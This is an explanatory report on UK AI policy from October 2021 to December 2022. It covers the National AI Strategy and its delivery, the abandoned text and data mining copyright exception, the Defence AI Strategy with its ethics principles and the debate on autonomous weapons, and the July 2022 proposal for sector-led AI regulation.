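# UK AI policy between the National AI Strategy and the white paper, October 2021 to December 2022

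## What did the 2021 strategy promise, and what had been delivered by July 2022?

Boris Johnson's government published the National AI Strategy, the United Kingdom's first, on 22 September 2021. In this ten-year plan, ministers undertook to fund research and skills, spread the use of AI through the economy, and decide how the state should regulate the technology. They left the decision on regulation to a white paper, a document in which a British government sets out firm proposals, often before it legislates, and promised it for early 2022. Liz Truss and then Rishi Sunak had succeeded Johnson by the end of 2022, and the white paper came out on 29 March 2023.

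Most of the bodies that had to carry out the plan were older than the plan itself. In April 2018 the government and the AI industry had agreed a "Sector Deal" worth nearly £1 billion. Two bodies came out of it:

- The Office for AI, a unit of officials shared by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS).
- The AI Council, a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector who met every quarter to advise ministers.

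The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), another government advisory body, worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI. In January 2021 the AI Council had published a "roadmap" of 16 recommendations, and its main request was for a national strategy.

Ministers granted the request eight months later. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) grouped their plans under three pillars: investment in people, data, computing power and finance; adoption of AI in every sector and region; and governance, meaning regulation, technical standards and the state's own conduct. Kwasi Kwarteng signed the document for BEIS and Nadine Dorries for DCMS. Under the strategy, the Office for AI was responsible for delivery and the AI Council for holding the government to account.

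Governance was the least settled of the three. In 2018 the government had agreed with the House of Lords that a general AI law would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. By 2021 officials could list the drawbacks: regulators might contradict one another or leave gaps where their remits met, AI policy might become just a part of data protection policy, and international bodies might settle the rules before the UK had a position. The white paper was to test the 2018 policy by comparing three options: removing existing burdens, keeping the sector-led approach, or adding principles that applied across all sectors.

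### The timetable and the results

The strategy opens with a table that groups actions under three deadlines, counted from publication. The first group was due within three months, by 22 December 2021. The second was due in six to twelve months, between late March and late September 2022, and the third after twelve months or more.

The National AI Strategy gave two dates for the white paper. Its table lists the paper among the actions for months six to twelve, but the main text gives "early 2022", both in the discussion of regulation and in the list of actions. Publication in the last days of March 2022 could have met both dates, but anything later would have missed the one in the main text.

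| Commitment | Due | Actual date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on copyright and patents | By December 2021 | 29 October 2021 | On time; ministers later withdrew the main proposal that followed |
| CDEI assurance roadmap | By December 2021 | December 2021 | On time |
| Defence AI Strategy | By December 2021 | 15 June 2022 | Almost six months late |
| Draft AI strategy for health and social care | Engagement by December 2021, launch in early 2022 | None reported | Absent from the July 2022 progress report |
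| Algorithmic transparency standard | Analysis by September 2022 | November 2021 | Early; first pilots complete by July 2022 |
| AI Standards Hub pilot | March to September 2022 | Announced January 2022 | Opened in October 2022, just outside the window |
| Review of computing capacity | March to September 2022 | March 2023 | Under way by July 2022, about six months late |
| White paper on regulation | "Early 2022" or March to September 2022 | 29 March 2023 | Six months late by the table, about a year by the text |
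| Open repository of AI challenges | March to September 2022 | None reported | Absent from the July 2022 progress report |
| Horizon scanning for AI safety | March to September 2022 | None by June 2023 | Still a proposal in June 2023 |

The commitments that the government met on time or early required little of it: a consultation, a description of work for others to do, and a standard at the pilot stage. The slower ones depended on departments agreeing on a policy.

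The assurance roadmap is a fair example of the first kind. "Assurance" means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that buyers, users and regulators have reliable evidence about them. The idea comes from accountancy, and firms were already selling such services for AI in 2021, but the market was fragmented. CDEI's roadmap set out which activities a mature market would need and who should do each one, but it imposed no duties.

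The Central Digital and Data Office, a unit of the Cabinet Office, produced the transparency standard, which gave public bodies a common way to publish information about the algorithms they use. A government-appointed commission on racial disparities had recommended a mandatory transparency duty for every public body whose algorithms affect significant decisions about individuals. In the strategy, ministers noted that recommendation but committed only to developing a standard.

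The compute review covered the hardware that developers use to train and run AI systems. A government report had suggested that Britain's large-scale computing lagged behind that of the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and ministers saw a widening gap between the computing power available to large companies and to researchers. The Office for AI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, were to publish a study of the country's needs by September 2022. By July 2022, DCMS had launched a broader "Future of Compute" review, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had led a study of research needs to inform it. The review came out in March 2023.

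### The Action Plan

On 18 July 2022, eleven days after Johnson announced that he would resign, the government published its progress report, the AI Action Plan. The same day it published its first outline of how it would regulate AI, in which it scheduled the white paper for "towards the end of the year".

The Action Plan was late too. In the strategy, ministers had promised "detailed and measurable plans" for the first stage before the end of 2021. Tom Rodden, then chief scientific adviser at DCMS, said in a slide presentation that the plan would cover monitoring, delivery and the level of investment. The published plan, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), whose formal title begins with the strategy's name, listed activities by department. Some items matched commitments made in 2021. Others, such as an update to a crop map of England and funding for a police database of child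 abuse images, did not correspond to any action listed in the strategy. Tom Whittaker, in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, credited the government with tangible results on governance but found it hard to match the plan's outcomes to the strategy's actions. Several overdue commitments, including the health strategy, are missing from the plan.

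The largest sum in it is the "over £2.3 billion" that the government had invested in AI since 2014. This was not new, as ministers had used the same figure at the launch in the UK government's *New ten-year plan to make the UK a global AI superpower*, a press release of September 2021. Michelle Donelan, by then Science Secretary, gave it again in March 2023 in a written answer, the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Because the total stayed the same for eighteen months while ministers announced more programmes, it does not measure current spending. It is also hard to check, because the items with stated amounts in the 2021 press release add up to about £1.2 billion, roughly half the total, and according to a footnote in the strategy, the figure leaves out defence and is not exhaustive.

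Two other items did involve new money. The first was £117 million from the Treasury for Centres for Doctoral Training, university centres that train PhD students. The Action Plan assigns the sum to "the 16" centres, but sixteen AI centres already existed in 2021, with funding of up to £100 million. The recipients the government named in October 2023 were 12 further centres, according to Startup Overseas' *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*, a repost of the official announcement. Either the plan changed or the Action Plan described it wrongly. The £117 million was "previously-announced" by then, but it made up nearly all of the £118 million in that day's headline.

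The second item was £23 million for up to 2,000 scholarships on conversion courses, which are master's degrees that retrain graduates of other subjects in AI and data science (ITPro, *UK gov funnels a further £23 million into AI scholarships*). The number of places was double that of the first phase. Together the two items come to £140 million, about 6 per cent of the headline figure.

Smaller sums included £35 million for businesses through the innovation agency Innovate UK and £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation. Ministers gave no total for new money, and the £1 million listed for the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, looks like the grant that the strategy had called "recently announced" ten months before.

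The government also did not say in the July 2022 Action Plan how anyone would judge the results. In 2021 it had promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals "to hold ourselves to account". In July 2022 it was still "committed to developing appropriate metrics" and left the subject to later editions of the plan. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) is the most authoritative assessment, but it covers only one of the strategy's aims, that the public sector should set an example in the safe and ethical use of AI. The auditors found no clear accountabilities, implementation plan or performance metrics for that aim, and the Action Plan had not supplied them. The Office for AI had set up a cross-government group to oversee delivery, but according to Think Digital Partners' *AI not widely used in government* (2024), the government disbanded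 the group in March 2022, four months before the Action Plan came out.

Ministers had promised to update the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022) action plan every year, but no later editions appeared. In September 2026 its official web page still listed only the original publication date, 18 July 2022, and no updates. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records an MP asking whether the government would update the strategy itself. Feryal Clark, a minister in the Labour government elected in July 2024, replied by pointing to a new document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

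### The text and data mining proposal

The copyright consultation opened on time and led to the only firm proposal to change the law that the Action Plan lists under AI adoption, but the change was never made.

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in a body of material. Developers do this when they train an AI system on books, pictures or computer code. The process normally involves copying, so they need either the owner's permission or an exception in copyright law. UK law already had an exception for non-commercial mining by anyone with lawful access to a work, for example through a subscription, but commercial developers had to negotiate permission with the owners.

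The consultation ran from October 2021 to January 2022 and drew 88 written submissions. On 28 June 2022 the government responded in the Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*. The government would leave the law unchanged on two of its three questions, patents for inventions devised by AI and copyright in works made by computers. On the third, it would introduce an exception allowing mining "for any purpose", including commercial use. Owners could still decide who had access to their works and charge for it. They could no longer charge extra for mining, according to a note to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, a press release issued the same day.

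Ministers argued that the change would make Britain a "location of choice" for AI development, and that leaving the EU had freed them to make it. Dame Wendy Hall, acting chair of the AI Council, and Research Libraries UK supported them. The proposal also had a practical motive: researchers in the life and social sciences had told the Intellectual Property Office that they could not find anyone to ask for permission to use much of the material on the internet.

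The creative industries objected within weeks. Photographers, music publishers, film-makers, magazines, the Premier League and the News Media Association wrote jointly to Kwarteng in July. According to Wiggin's *News Media reports on dissatisfaction of content creators*, they accused his department of acting without understanding the effect on their markets and without naming any market failure that would justify the exception. They also believed that it would breach the UK's treaty obligations. A second group, the Publishers Content Forum, warned that publishers who could not charge for mining would put free material behind paywalls. Pinsent Masons' *UK text and data mining copyright exception proposals* quotes Dan Conway of the Publishers Association calling the plan "a sledgehammer to crack a nut". Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, pointed out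 that the EU's 2019 exception let copyright owners opt out of commercial mining, which the British one would not allow.

On the evidence, the objectors had a good case. Asked in Parliament about the cost to the creative industries, the business minister Jane Hunt replied that the consultation had produced "very limited quantitative evidence" of impact and that an impact assessment would come with the legislation (UK Parliament, *Arts*, 2022). Respondents on both sides had failed to supply figures, but the government was the one proposing to change the law. The proposed exemption was also too broad, because the difficulty of tracing who owns a web page is no reason to exempt the mining of works whose owners are easy to find and already sell licences for it.

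Dorries defended the plan in the Commons a week after its publication. By the winter, her old department had turned against it. Julia Lopez, a DCMS minister, told a House of Lords committee she was "fairly confident" it would not go ahead, and on 17 January 2023 the committee called it misguided and asked for an immediate pause, according to the UK Parliament's *Don’t let complacency jeopardise the creative industries*. The Intellectual Property Office was still discussing "implementation options".

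In a debate on 1 February 2023, George Freeman, the minister responsible for both AI and intellectual property, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". Pressed on whether this was government policy, he admitted that departments had not all formally agreed to it. He said the lesson was that governments should "try not to legislate in periods of political turmoil". He also said, wrongly, that the proposals had come out after he left office. He resigned in July 2022, and the press release of 28 June quotes him, as Science and Innovation Minister, welcoming "our new UK rules on copyright and data mining".

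Almost a year later, in January 2024, the government formally confirmed to a Commons committee that it would not pursue a broad exception, according to Lewis Silkin's *Connected tech* (2024). A later government consulted on an exception with an opt-out, dropped it as the preferred option in March 2026, and had still not said by October what it would do instead, according to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter from the committee's chair.

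### The two safety commitments

The strategy also has a short passage on long-term risk, which was unusual for a government document in 2021. Ministers wrote that they took seriously the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning a system with broad, human-like abilities whose aims conflict with those of people. They committed to setting up "horizon scanning functions", teams or routines for spotting developments early, within six to twelve months to improve the government's awareness of AI safety. The Office for AI would coordinate the assessment of long-term risks across departments and look at whether the government had enough technical expertise. Over a longer period, officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to find out what the public sector could do to advance AI safely and reduce catastrophic risks.

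The Action Plan covers neither. Its nearest entries concern the ethics of defence AI and internal rules at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

Ministers' answers in Parliament suggest that nothing was in place for horizon scanning by the deadline. In a reply given after July 2022, while the Office for AI was still drafting the white paper, a minister said that the government's approach would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" of immediate and long-term risks (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). In June 2023, almost nine months after the deadline, the technology minister Paul Scully listed horizon scanning among the new central functions that the white paper proposed (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

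There is even less public evidence of the study of catastrophic risks. It had no firm deadline, and officials may have done classified or internal work on it. The first visible government effort of this kind was the Frontier AI Taskforce, set up in 2023 to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. It was 18 weeks old when it reported, shortly before the international AI safety summit that November. The taskforce said its mission came from the Prime Minister, who by then was Sunak.

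## What did the Defence AI Strategy commit the armed forces to?

The Ministry of Defence (MOD), under Defence Secretary Ben Wallace, published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022, almost six months late. The strategy aimed to make the MOD, in AI, "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size", but included no measure of success and no budget for this aim. A companion policy on safety, law and ethics, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, came out with it. In the written statement to Parliament launching both documents, recorded in Hansard, ministers called getting the ethics right "a particularly important requirement".

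The MOD already had more than 200 AI research and development programmes. In May 2021 soldiers tried out a machine-learning planning tool on a NATO exercise in Estonia. The MOD said the tool was much faster than the human team and its results were at least as good, though the strategy gives no figures.

### The argument from Ukraine

The strategy was published in June 2022, less than four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Wallace wrote in his foreword that the war had brought back "industrial-age warfare" and that British forces had to be able to fight a conventional enemy. He argued that they also needed AI, because the invasion had followed years of hostile activity short of open war and the forces had to be ready for both.

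The Defence AI Strategy mentions Ukraine only in its foreword. In the chapters, officials based their case on competition with Russia and China and on the prospect of attacks too fast for people to handle. Some of their examples were weak. One was a boat full of explosives that Houthi forces used to damage a Saudi frigate in 2017, though officials conceded that such craft might only steer between satellite-navigation points.

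Better evidence had emerged by 2025, when the House of Commons Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*. By then Ukraine was using AI to analyse battlefield data and locate Russian units, and some of its drones could find and attack targets after jamming had cut them off from their pilots.

### Objectives and deadlines

| Objective | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Make the MOD "AI ready" | Teach all senior leaders about AI; create a skills framework and a head of the AI profession; organise data so that AI systems can use it; provide cloud computing for secret material by the end of 2022 and for more highly classified material by 2024 |
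| Adopt AI "at pace and scale" | Roll out mature tools in logistics, maintenance, personnel and intelligence; fund research on new military capabilities; protect AI systems from attack; work with allies, above all the United States |
| Strengthen the UK's defence AI industry | Set up a network linking defence and security bodies with companies and universities; give developers more access to data, computing and test facilities; simplify buying from small firms |
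| Shape AI development abroad | Promote responsible military use; limit the spread of "military grade" AI; develop codes of conduct to prevent accidental escalation; study extreme risks |

Few of these steps had dates. Every command and major unit had to respond formally within six months, and senior officials were to review progress every year and update the strategy after two years. On several harder questions, the MOD promised only to explore options, including extra pay for AI specialists, a separate military trade for AI operators, and a rule that new equipment must be "AI ready".

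The fourth objective includes a promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks". The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that had commented on drafts, welcomed the promise and asked for an advisory panel on such risks in defence.

The strategy gave much of the practical work to a new Defence AI Centre, which brought together specialists from the MOD's digital, research and equipment organisations. The centre was to champion AI across the forces, help teams develop projects and expand them quickly, and provide shared data services and expertise. It was also to write technical standards, a handbook for practitioners and a "playbook" of promising uses. The MOD published the playbook in February 2024. The strategy lists "initial operating capability" for the centre among the MOD's immediate priorities, although an earlier chapter records that the centre had reached that stage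 in April 2022.

Longer-term research stayed with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which ran a defence AI research centre with the Alan Turing Institute. The MOD also planned to work with a Turing programme on using digital models and simulations to design and test systems with less risk.

The Defence AI Centre and a separate policy unit, the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, shared responsibility for coordination. The MOD said there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, later told MPs that good people were working hard "within a slightly fragmented system".

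### The five principles

Ministers left defence out of the civilian rules that they outlined in July 2022, so the companion policy mattered more than an ordinary ethics statement. It has five principles:

- Human-centricity: teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including "targets of military action", while taking account of military necessity.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must answer for each part of a system from development to disposal, and nobody may deploy it without clear lines of accountability.
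- Understanding: the people who work with a system must know enough about its purpose and limits, and the MOD must be able to audit either the system or its outputs.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended bias and harm and reduce them, including when a system learns or moves to a new setting.
- Reliability: systems must perform as intended and be secure, and the MOD must keep testing them.

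The MOD wrote the principles with CDEI after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. They tested drafts on hypothetical military uses. CDEI also helped to create an ethics advisory panel, according to its blog post *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), which now carries CDEI's later name, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

The principles covered every use of AI from the back office to the battlefield, and everyone who developed or operated the systems was to apply them. Each of the MOD's main spending units, such as the service commands, would have an officer accountable for putting them into practice. The principles were departmental policy and did not change the law. The rule closest to a veto was that the officer in charge of a system's safety should not accept it unless satisfied that they could control it.

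The panel had no veto. It advised Laurence Lee, the MOD's second most senior official, who was in charge of the ethical framework and also chaired the panel. Five of its 15 members, including Lee, held posts at the MOD. By June 2022 it had met three times and had played no part in policy on autonomous weapons or AI safety.

### Human control, nuclear weapons and a treaty

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that finds, chooses and attacks targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set its "operational parameters" beforehand, without necessarily approving each attack. For example, the MOD said a ship's defences might have to open fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react.

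In an annex, the MOD added that the UK "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". It opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Lawyers would continue to review every new weapon, as the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires.

In the strategy, the MOD promised to ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", whatever use the UK made of AI in its "strategic systems". It urged other nuclear states to promise the same. The commitment reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for people, but it does not rule out AI in the systems that inform that decision, such as early warning.

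The MOD considered existing humanitarian law the best way to regulate new weapons. It neither backed a new treaty on autonomous weapons nor rejected one outright. It wanted the UN talks in Geneva to focus on norms of use, because countries would struggle to agree on definitions, and it was open to codes of conduct, "positive obligations" and new ways to report or verify what states were doing.

### The missing definition

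An earlier British definition limited autonomous weapons to those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The campaign group Article 36 wrote in its commentary *Lords AI committee* that this put them "in the realm of science fiction". The group's managing director, Richard Moyes, later sat on the MOD's ethics panel. A House of Lords committee had warned that such unclear language could lead to "an ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry". The 2022 documents do not use the old wording, and the MOD offered no formal replacement.

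A second Lords committee spent most of 2023 on AI in weapon systems. Professor Christian Enemark told its members, according to a UK Parliament transcript, that the government seemed to prefer a policy on "AI-enabled" weapons to one on autonomous weapons. The MOD told the committee that such terms had taken on meanings beyond the literal ones and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date. The committee answered in the UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), a summary of its report, that other states had written flexible definitions. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator.

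Ministers refused to adopt an official definition in February 2024. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) argued that campaigners would treat any such definition as the starting point for a ban, and that this would threaten British defence "at the worst possible time", given the war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording covered what a system could do but ignored the controls on it.

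The second objection has some force, because a missile battery with an automatic mode that its crew never used might count as fully autonomous. But ministers could have proposed a definition that took controls into account, and they did not. Lord Clement-Jones argued in April 2024 that, without a definition, the government can keep asserting that it has no fully autonomous weapons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024). Outsiders cannot test the 2022 pledge until the MOD says which weapons the pledge covers.

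The committee also wanted a swift international agreement to prohibit weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. The UK Government replied that existing law was enough, though it had co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in March 2023 and later supported a mandate for the Geneva group to draft "elements of an instrument" by 2025, whose legal form was left open. When the committee asked Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications, ministers repeated the narrower pledge of human political control.

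### Enforcing the principles

*Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a critique of the government's reply by the campaign group Drone Wars, describes the Lords committee as drawn entirely from the political and security establishment. The committee nevertheless called for stronger oversight. It found that the government had not yet lived up to its claims of transparency, and it asked the MOD to publish the ethics panel's minutes and to let the panel examine autonomous weapons.

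Ministers accepted that they had "more to do" and promised to publish the panel's minutes. They argued that its terms of reference already covered autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's absence from that policy in 2022. The panel had met only six times by then.

The MOD responded mainly with a directive issued later in 2024, *JSP 936 Part 1*, which turned the principles into instructions for staff. It carries more weight than the 2022 policy, but officials wrote that they did not expect everything to be in place "overnight" and did not want to "handicap" research. Under the directive's framework, Responsible AI Senior Officers must make sure that their organisations have the right processes and ways to escalate problems, as the MOD explains in its summary of their first report. These officers work for the organisations they check. Every major part of the MOD had appointed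 one by the time of that report, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The 2022 policy had already called for an accountable officer in each main spending unit, so this part of it took about three years.

### Data, skills and money

In 2022 the MOD admitted that its data was too often "stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded", and it warned of a "severe skills deficit". Its remedies were common data standards, new career paths and possibly higher pay.

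The Lords committee found in 2023 that MOD salaries for AI work were about half those in industry. The UK Government replied that the public sector might not be able to compete on pay but could offer interesting problems and a sense of purpose. It was still looking for "freedoms and flexibility" on allowances and was about to appoint someone to lead on AI talent.

The House of Commons Defence Committee asked for an annual figure for defence AI spending. Ministers said this was "extremely challenging" because AI is usually one component of a larger programme, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone. The difficulty is real, but without an estimate nobody outside the MOD can tell whether it funded its ambitions. One witness, Simona Soare of Lancaster University, cited an estimate that Britain invested twice as much in defence AI as France and Germany. But in January 2025 the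 committee found a "gap between the department's rhetoric and the reality". It called the defence AI sector under-developed and thought the MOD too often treated AI as a novelty. It did not examine autonomous weapons, which it left to the Lords report.

By mid-2026 the MOD was making many of the same promises again. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the MOD's letter to staff of 10 June, the Defence Secretary John Healey and the heads of the department promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", two years after the refresh of the 2022 strategy was due. They also promised to update the skills framework, open up career paths, connect the department's databases and develop a "legal and ethical framework" for AI. Each part of defence would again write its own plan.

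Other parts of the letter were new. A Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce was to put AI into intelligence analysis, electronic warfare, operational planning and drone swarms. The MOD would also seek American help to access the most advanced US models. Procurement had already changed. Since April 2026 a three-month route has been open for buying AI and software, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*.

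Ukraine had featured only in Wallace's foreword to the strategy. In August 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026) in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*. They put planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030 and warn that such rapid investment could make the country less secure unless testing becomes mandatory. In 2022 the MOD had promised a "comprehensive framework" for testing and certifying military AI but set no deadline.

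## How did the July 2022 paper propose to regulate AI?

A month after the MOD issued its principles for defence, DCMS published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), the government's first outline of how it would regulate civilian AI. Nadine Dorries, still Secretary of State, proposed that Britain's existing regulators apply six general principles, each in its own field, without an AI bill or an AI regulator.

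### Four problems with existing law

Parliament had passed no law specifically about AI, but older laws already covered many uses of it. Data protection law has rules on automated decisions, for example, and equality law applies when software discriminates. DCMS found four problems with this patchwork:

- Lack of clarity: the authors of these laws had not had AI in mind, so it was often a matter of interpretation whether a law applied. Small firms without lawyers found this hardest.
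- Overlaps: several regulators might oversee the same system for the same reason and give contradictory instructions.
- Inconsistency: regulators had different powers, and some had done far more about AI than others. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, could fine offenders. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could not.
- Gaps: existing law might not push developers to put safety first, explain their systems' decisions or settle who was responsible for them. DCMS also mentioned wider harms, such as the effect of deepfakes on public debate.

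The evidence that these problems held businesses back was thin. DCMS cited a survey in which 70 per cent of firms wanted more information about legal requirements, but the question was about collecting, using and sharing data. It also cited Meta's 2021 decision to shut down facial recognition on Facebook because of unclear rules, but the shutdown was worldwide, so it is weak evidence about British law.

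### Adaptiveness and autonomy

DCMS defined AI by two characteristics. A system is adaptive if it has learned from data and does not simply follow instructions a programmer wrote. People often cannot see the patterns it has learned, so they may be unable to explain a particular result. A system is autonomous if it can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who should be responsible for those decisions.

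The department chose these characteristics because they make it hard to explain a system's decisions and to assign responsibility for them, and older laws may not cope with those problems. A program that calculates income tax from fixed rates is automatic, but its programmers can point to the rule behind every figure. DCMS's own examples were a self-driving car and a language model, which produces text in response to a written prompt, as ChatGPT did when it came out four months later.

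The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 built on EU product safety law and contained a relatively fixed definition of AI. DCMS accepted that this approach could help harmonise rules across many countries, but it thought a single definition was too crude for a technology with so many uses and feared it would hinder innovation. It also rejected having no definition, which would have given regulators complete freedom but left businesses and the public not knowing what the rules covered. Courts might also have ended up defining AI differently in each sector.

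As a compromise, the paper proposed that the government set out two core characteristics of AI, adaptiveness and autonomy, and that regulators write more detailed definitions for their own fields. This would keep the definition flexible, but a firm that worked in two sectors could face two definitions.

### The six principles

DCMS based its cross-sectoral principles on those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

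| Principle | What DCMS expected |
|---|---|
| Safety | Every regulator assesses whether AI could endanger people in its field and manages the risk in proportion, as it would for other technology |
| Security and reliability | Systems do what their makers claim in normal use; developers test them and use relevant, representative data |
| Transparency and explainability | Regulators may require information about a system's purpose, data and logic, and may ban unexplainable decisions in some high-risk settings, such as tribunals |
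| Fairness | Regulators decide what fairness means in their field and where it matters; decisions with a large effect on people are justifiable and not arbitrary |
| Legal responsibility | An identifiable person or company is always accountable and liable for what a system does |
| Redress | People can still contest a decision when an organisation has used AI to make it, subject to context and proportionality |

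Each regulator would work out what the principles meant in its field, then decide "if, when and how" the firms it oversaw had to show they had followed them. DCMS wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures first. According to *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook*, a UK government press release of the same day, another option was a "sandbox", a trial scheme in which firms check a product's safety before putting it on the market.

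The principles would be non-statutory at first, so ministers would ask regulators to apply them, but regulators would have no legal duty to do so. DCMS argued that this would let it revise the principles quickly as the technology changed. It wrote in the paper that they "will not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations". This is a better guide to the proposal than the press release, in which ministers wrote that regulators "must apply" the principles.

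A regulator could still punish a firm for breaking a law the regulator already enforced, but not for ignoring a principle. The fairness principle would therefore have had the most force where a statute already required fairness, as data protection law does.

DCMS saw no need for legislation yet, but thought it might later have to legislate to update regulators' powers, make regulators coordinate or create new institutions. It would consider new powers over particular uses of AI only where nothing else could deal with a serious risk.

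### The start-up example

DCMS illustrated the scheme with an imaginary start-up that has built a customer service platform on a large language model. The company would like to offer legal and financial advice, and perhaps medical advice, but holds back because it does not know what the rules require and assumes that compliance will be expensive. Under the new framework, regulators would act jointly or in coordination to set out clear expectations, including any licences, technical standards or named responsible staff the company needed. The company could then plan its products around the rules and spend less on lawyers.

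DCMS did not name the regulators. Under the law as it stood, these would have been the main ones:

| Service | Regulators | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | The Solicitors Regulation Authority, if a law firm that it regulates provides the service | In England and Wales anyone may give most kinds of legal advice, so possibly no legal regulator would oversee the start-up |
| Financial advice | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | When a chatbot's general information becomes advice that only an authorised firm may give |
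| Medical advice | The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, if the software is a medical device; the Care Quality Commission, if the company provides care in England | When a general chatbot counts as a medical device |
| All three | The ICO on personal data, the EHRC on discrimination, the Competition and Markets Authority on consumer law | Which guidance to follow if they disagree |

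A bigger uncertainty was who would be responsible for the language model. A start-up usually pays a larger company for access to such a model. If the model invents a drug dose, someone must be liable under the fifth principle, but DCMS did not say whether that meant the start-up or the model's developer. None of these regulators oversaw model developers as such. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI wrote in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) that the government's 2022 strategy was to have regulators govern AI where people used it and to avoid regulating the technology directly.

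### The case for the approach

The danger of an AI system depends largely on its use, which was the best argument for DCMS's plan. The government's eventual white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), contrasts a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop with a similar one that helps to diagnose illness. Regulators who know a field can tell such cases apart better than legislators writing a general law. They can also revise their guidance when a fixed list of risky uses would be out of date. Some regulators added that risk assessments should count the benefits lost by not using AI, for example in healthcare.

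BCS, the professional body for IT, also argued in evidence to a Commons inquiry that autumn that organisations should be free to innovate, provided they could show that they were ethical, competent and accountable against relevant standards (BCS, 2022). DCMS had left regulators to decide whether to require any proof from firms.

DCMS invited comments for ten weeks, until 26 September 2022. It received more than 130 responses, and officials also met 39 stakeholders. Respondents included start-ups, large technology companies, regulators, lawyers, unions and the devolved administrations.

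According to the UK government's summary in the white paper, there was strong support for leaving AI regulation to existing regulators, and respondents generally agreed that the principles covered the main risks. They largely approved of the two characteristics used to define AI, though some did not find the definition "user-friendly" on its own. They wanted more detail on how much risk was acceptable, how firms should comply and who would keep regulators consistent. The summary uses "many" and "some" instead of numbers, so readers cannot tell how opinion divided between businesses and other respondents.

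### Objections and the government's replies

The best evidence that regulators were not ready came from a study that the Office for AI had commissioned. The Alan Turing Institute published the study, *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, on the same day as the July 2022 paper. Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes. They found that many regulators were at an early stage with AI and that all faced similar obstacles, including a lack of skills, money and coordination. Existing forums reached only some regulators and had no secure funding. The main one for digital matters, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, had four members.

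Aitken and colleagues proposed a shared hub that would train regulators' staff, build tools for them, map risks and look for gaps in the rules. Joining would be voluntary, and the host would be a politically independent centre of excellence in AI. That description fits the Alan Turing Institute itself, which is a reason to treat the proposal, but not the findings on skills, with some caution.

DCMS admitted in July 2022 that some regulators lacked expertise. It promised to consider "pooled capabilities" and secondments from industry and universities, but did not promise any money. The government later examined a small group of regulators whose work AI was likely to affect most and also found that some were far ahead of others. Respondents to the call for views suggested expanding the existing forum, creating a new coordinating body or putting one regulator in the lead. Ministers decided that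 central government would coordinate the regulators, at least at first. The industry association techUK was still asking for more money for regulators after the white paper.

Even with more funding, regulators would leave some activities uncovered, as the start-up's legal advice shows. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a briefing on the white paper by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, found "significant gaps" in the British system and called for clearer rights and new institutions. The institute had already argued for cross-sector legislation in November 2021, more than seven months before ministers chose a non-statutory approach.

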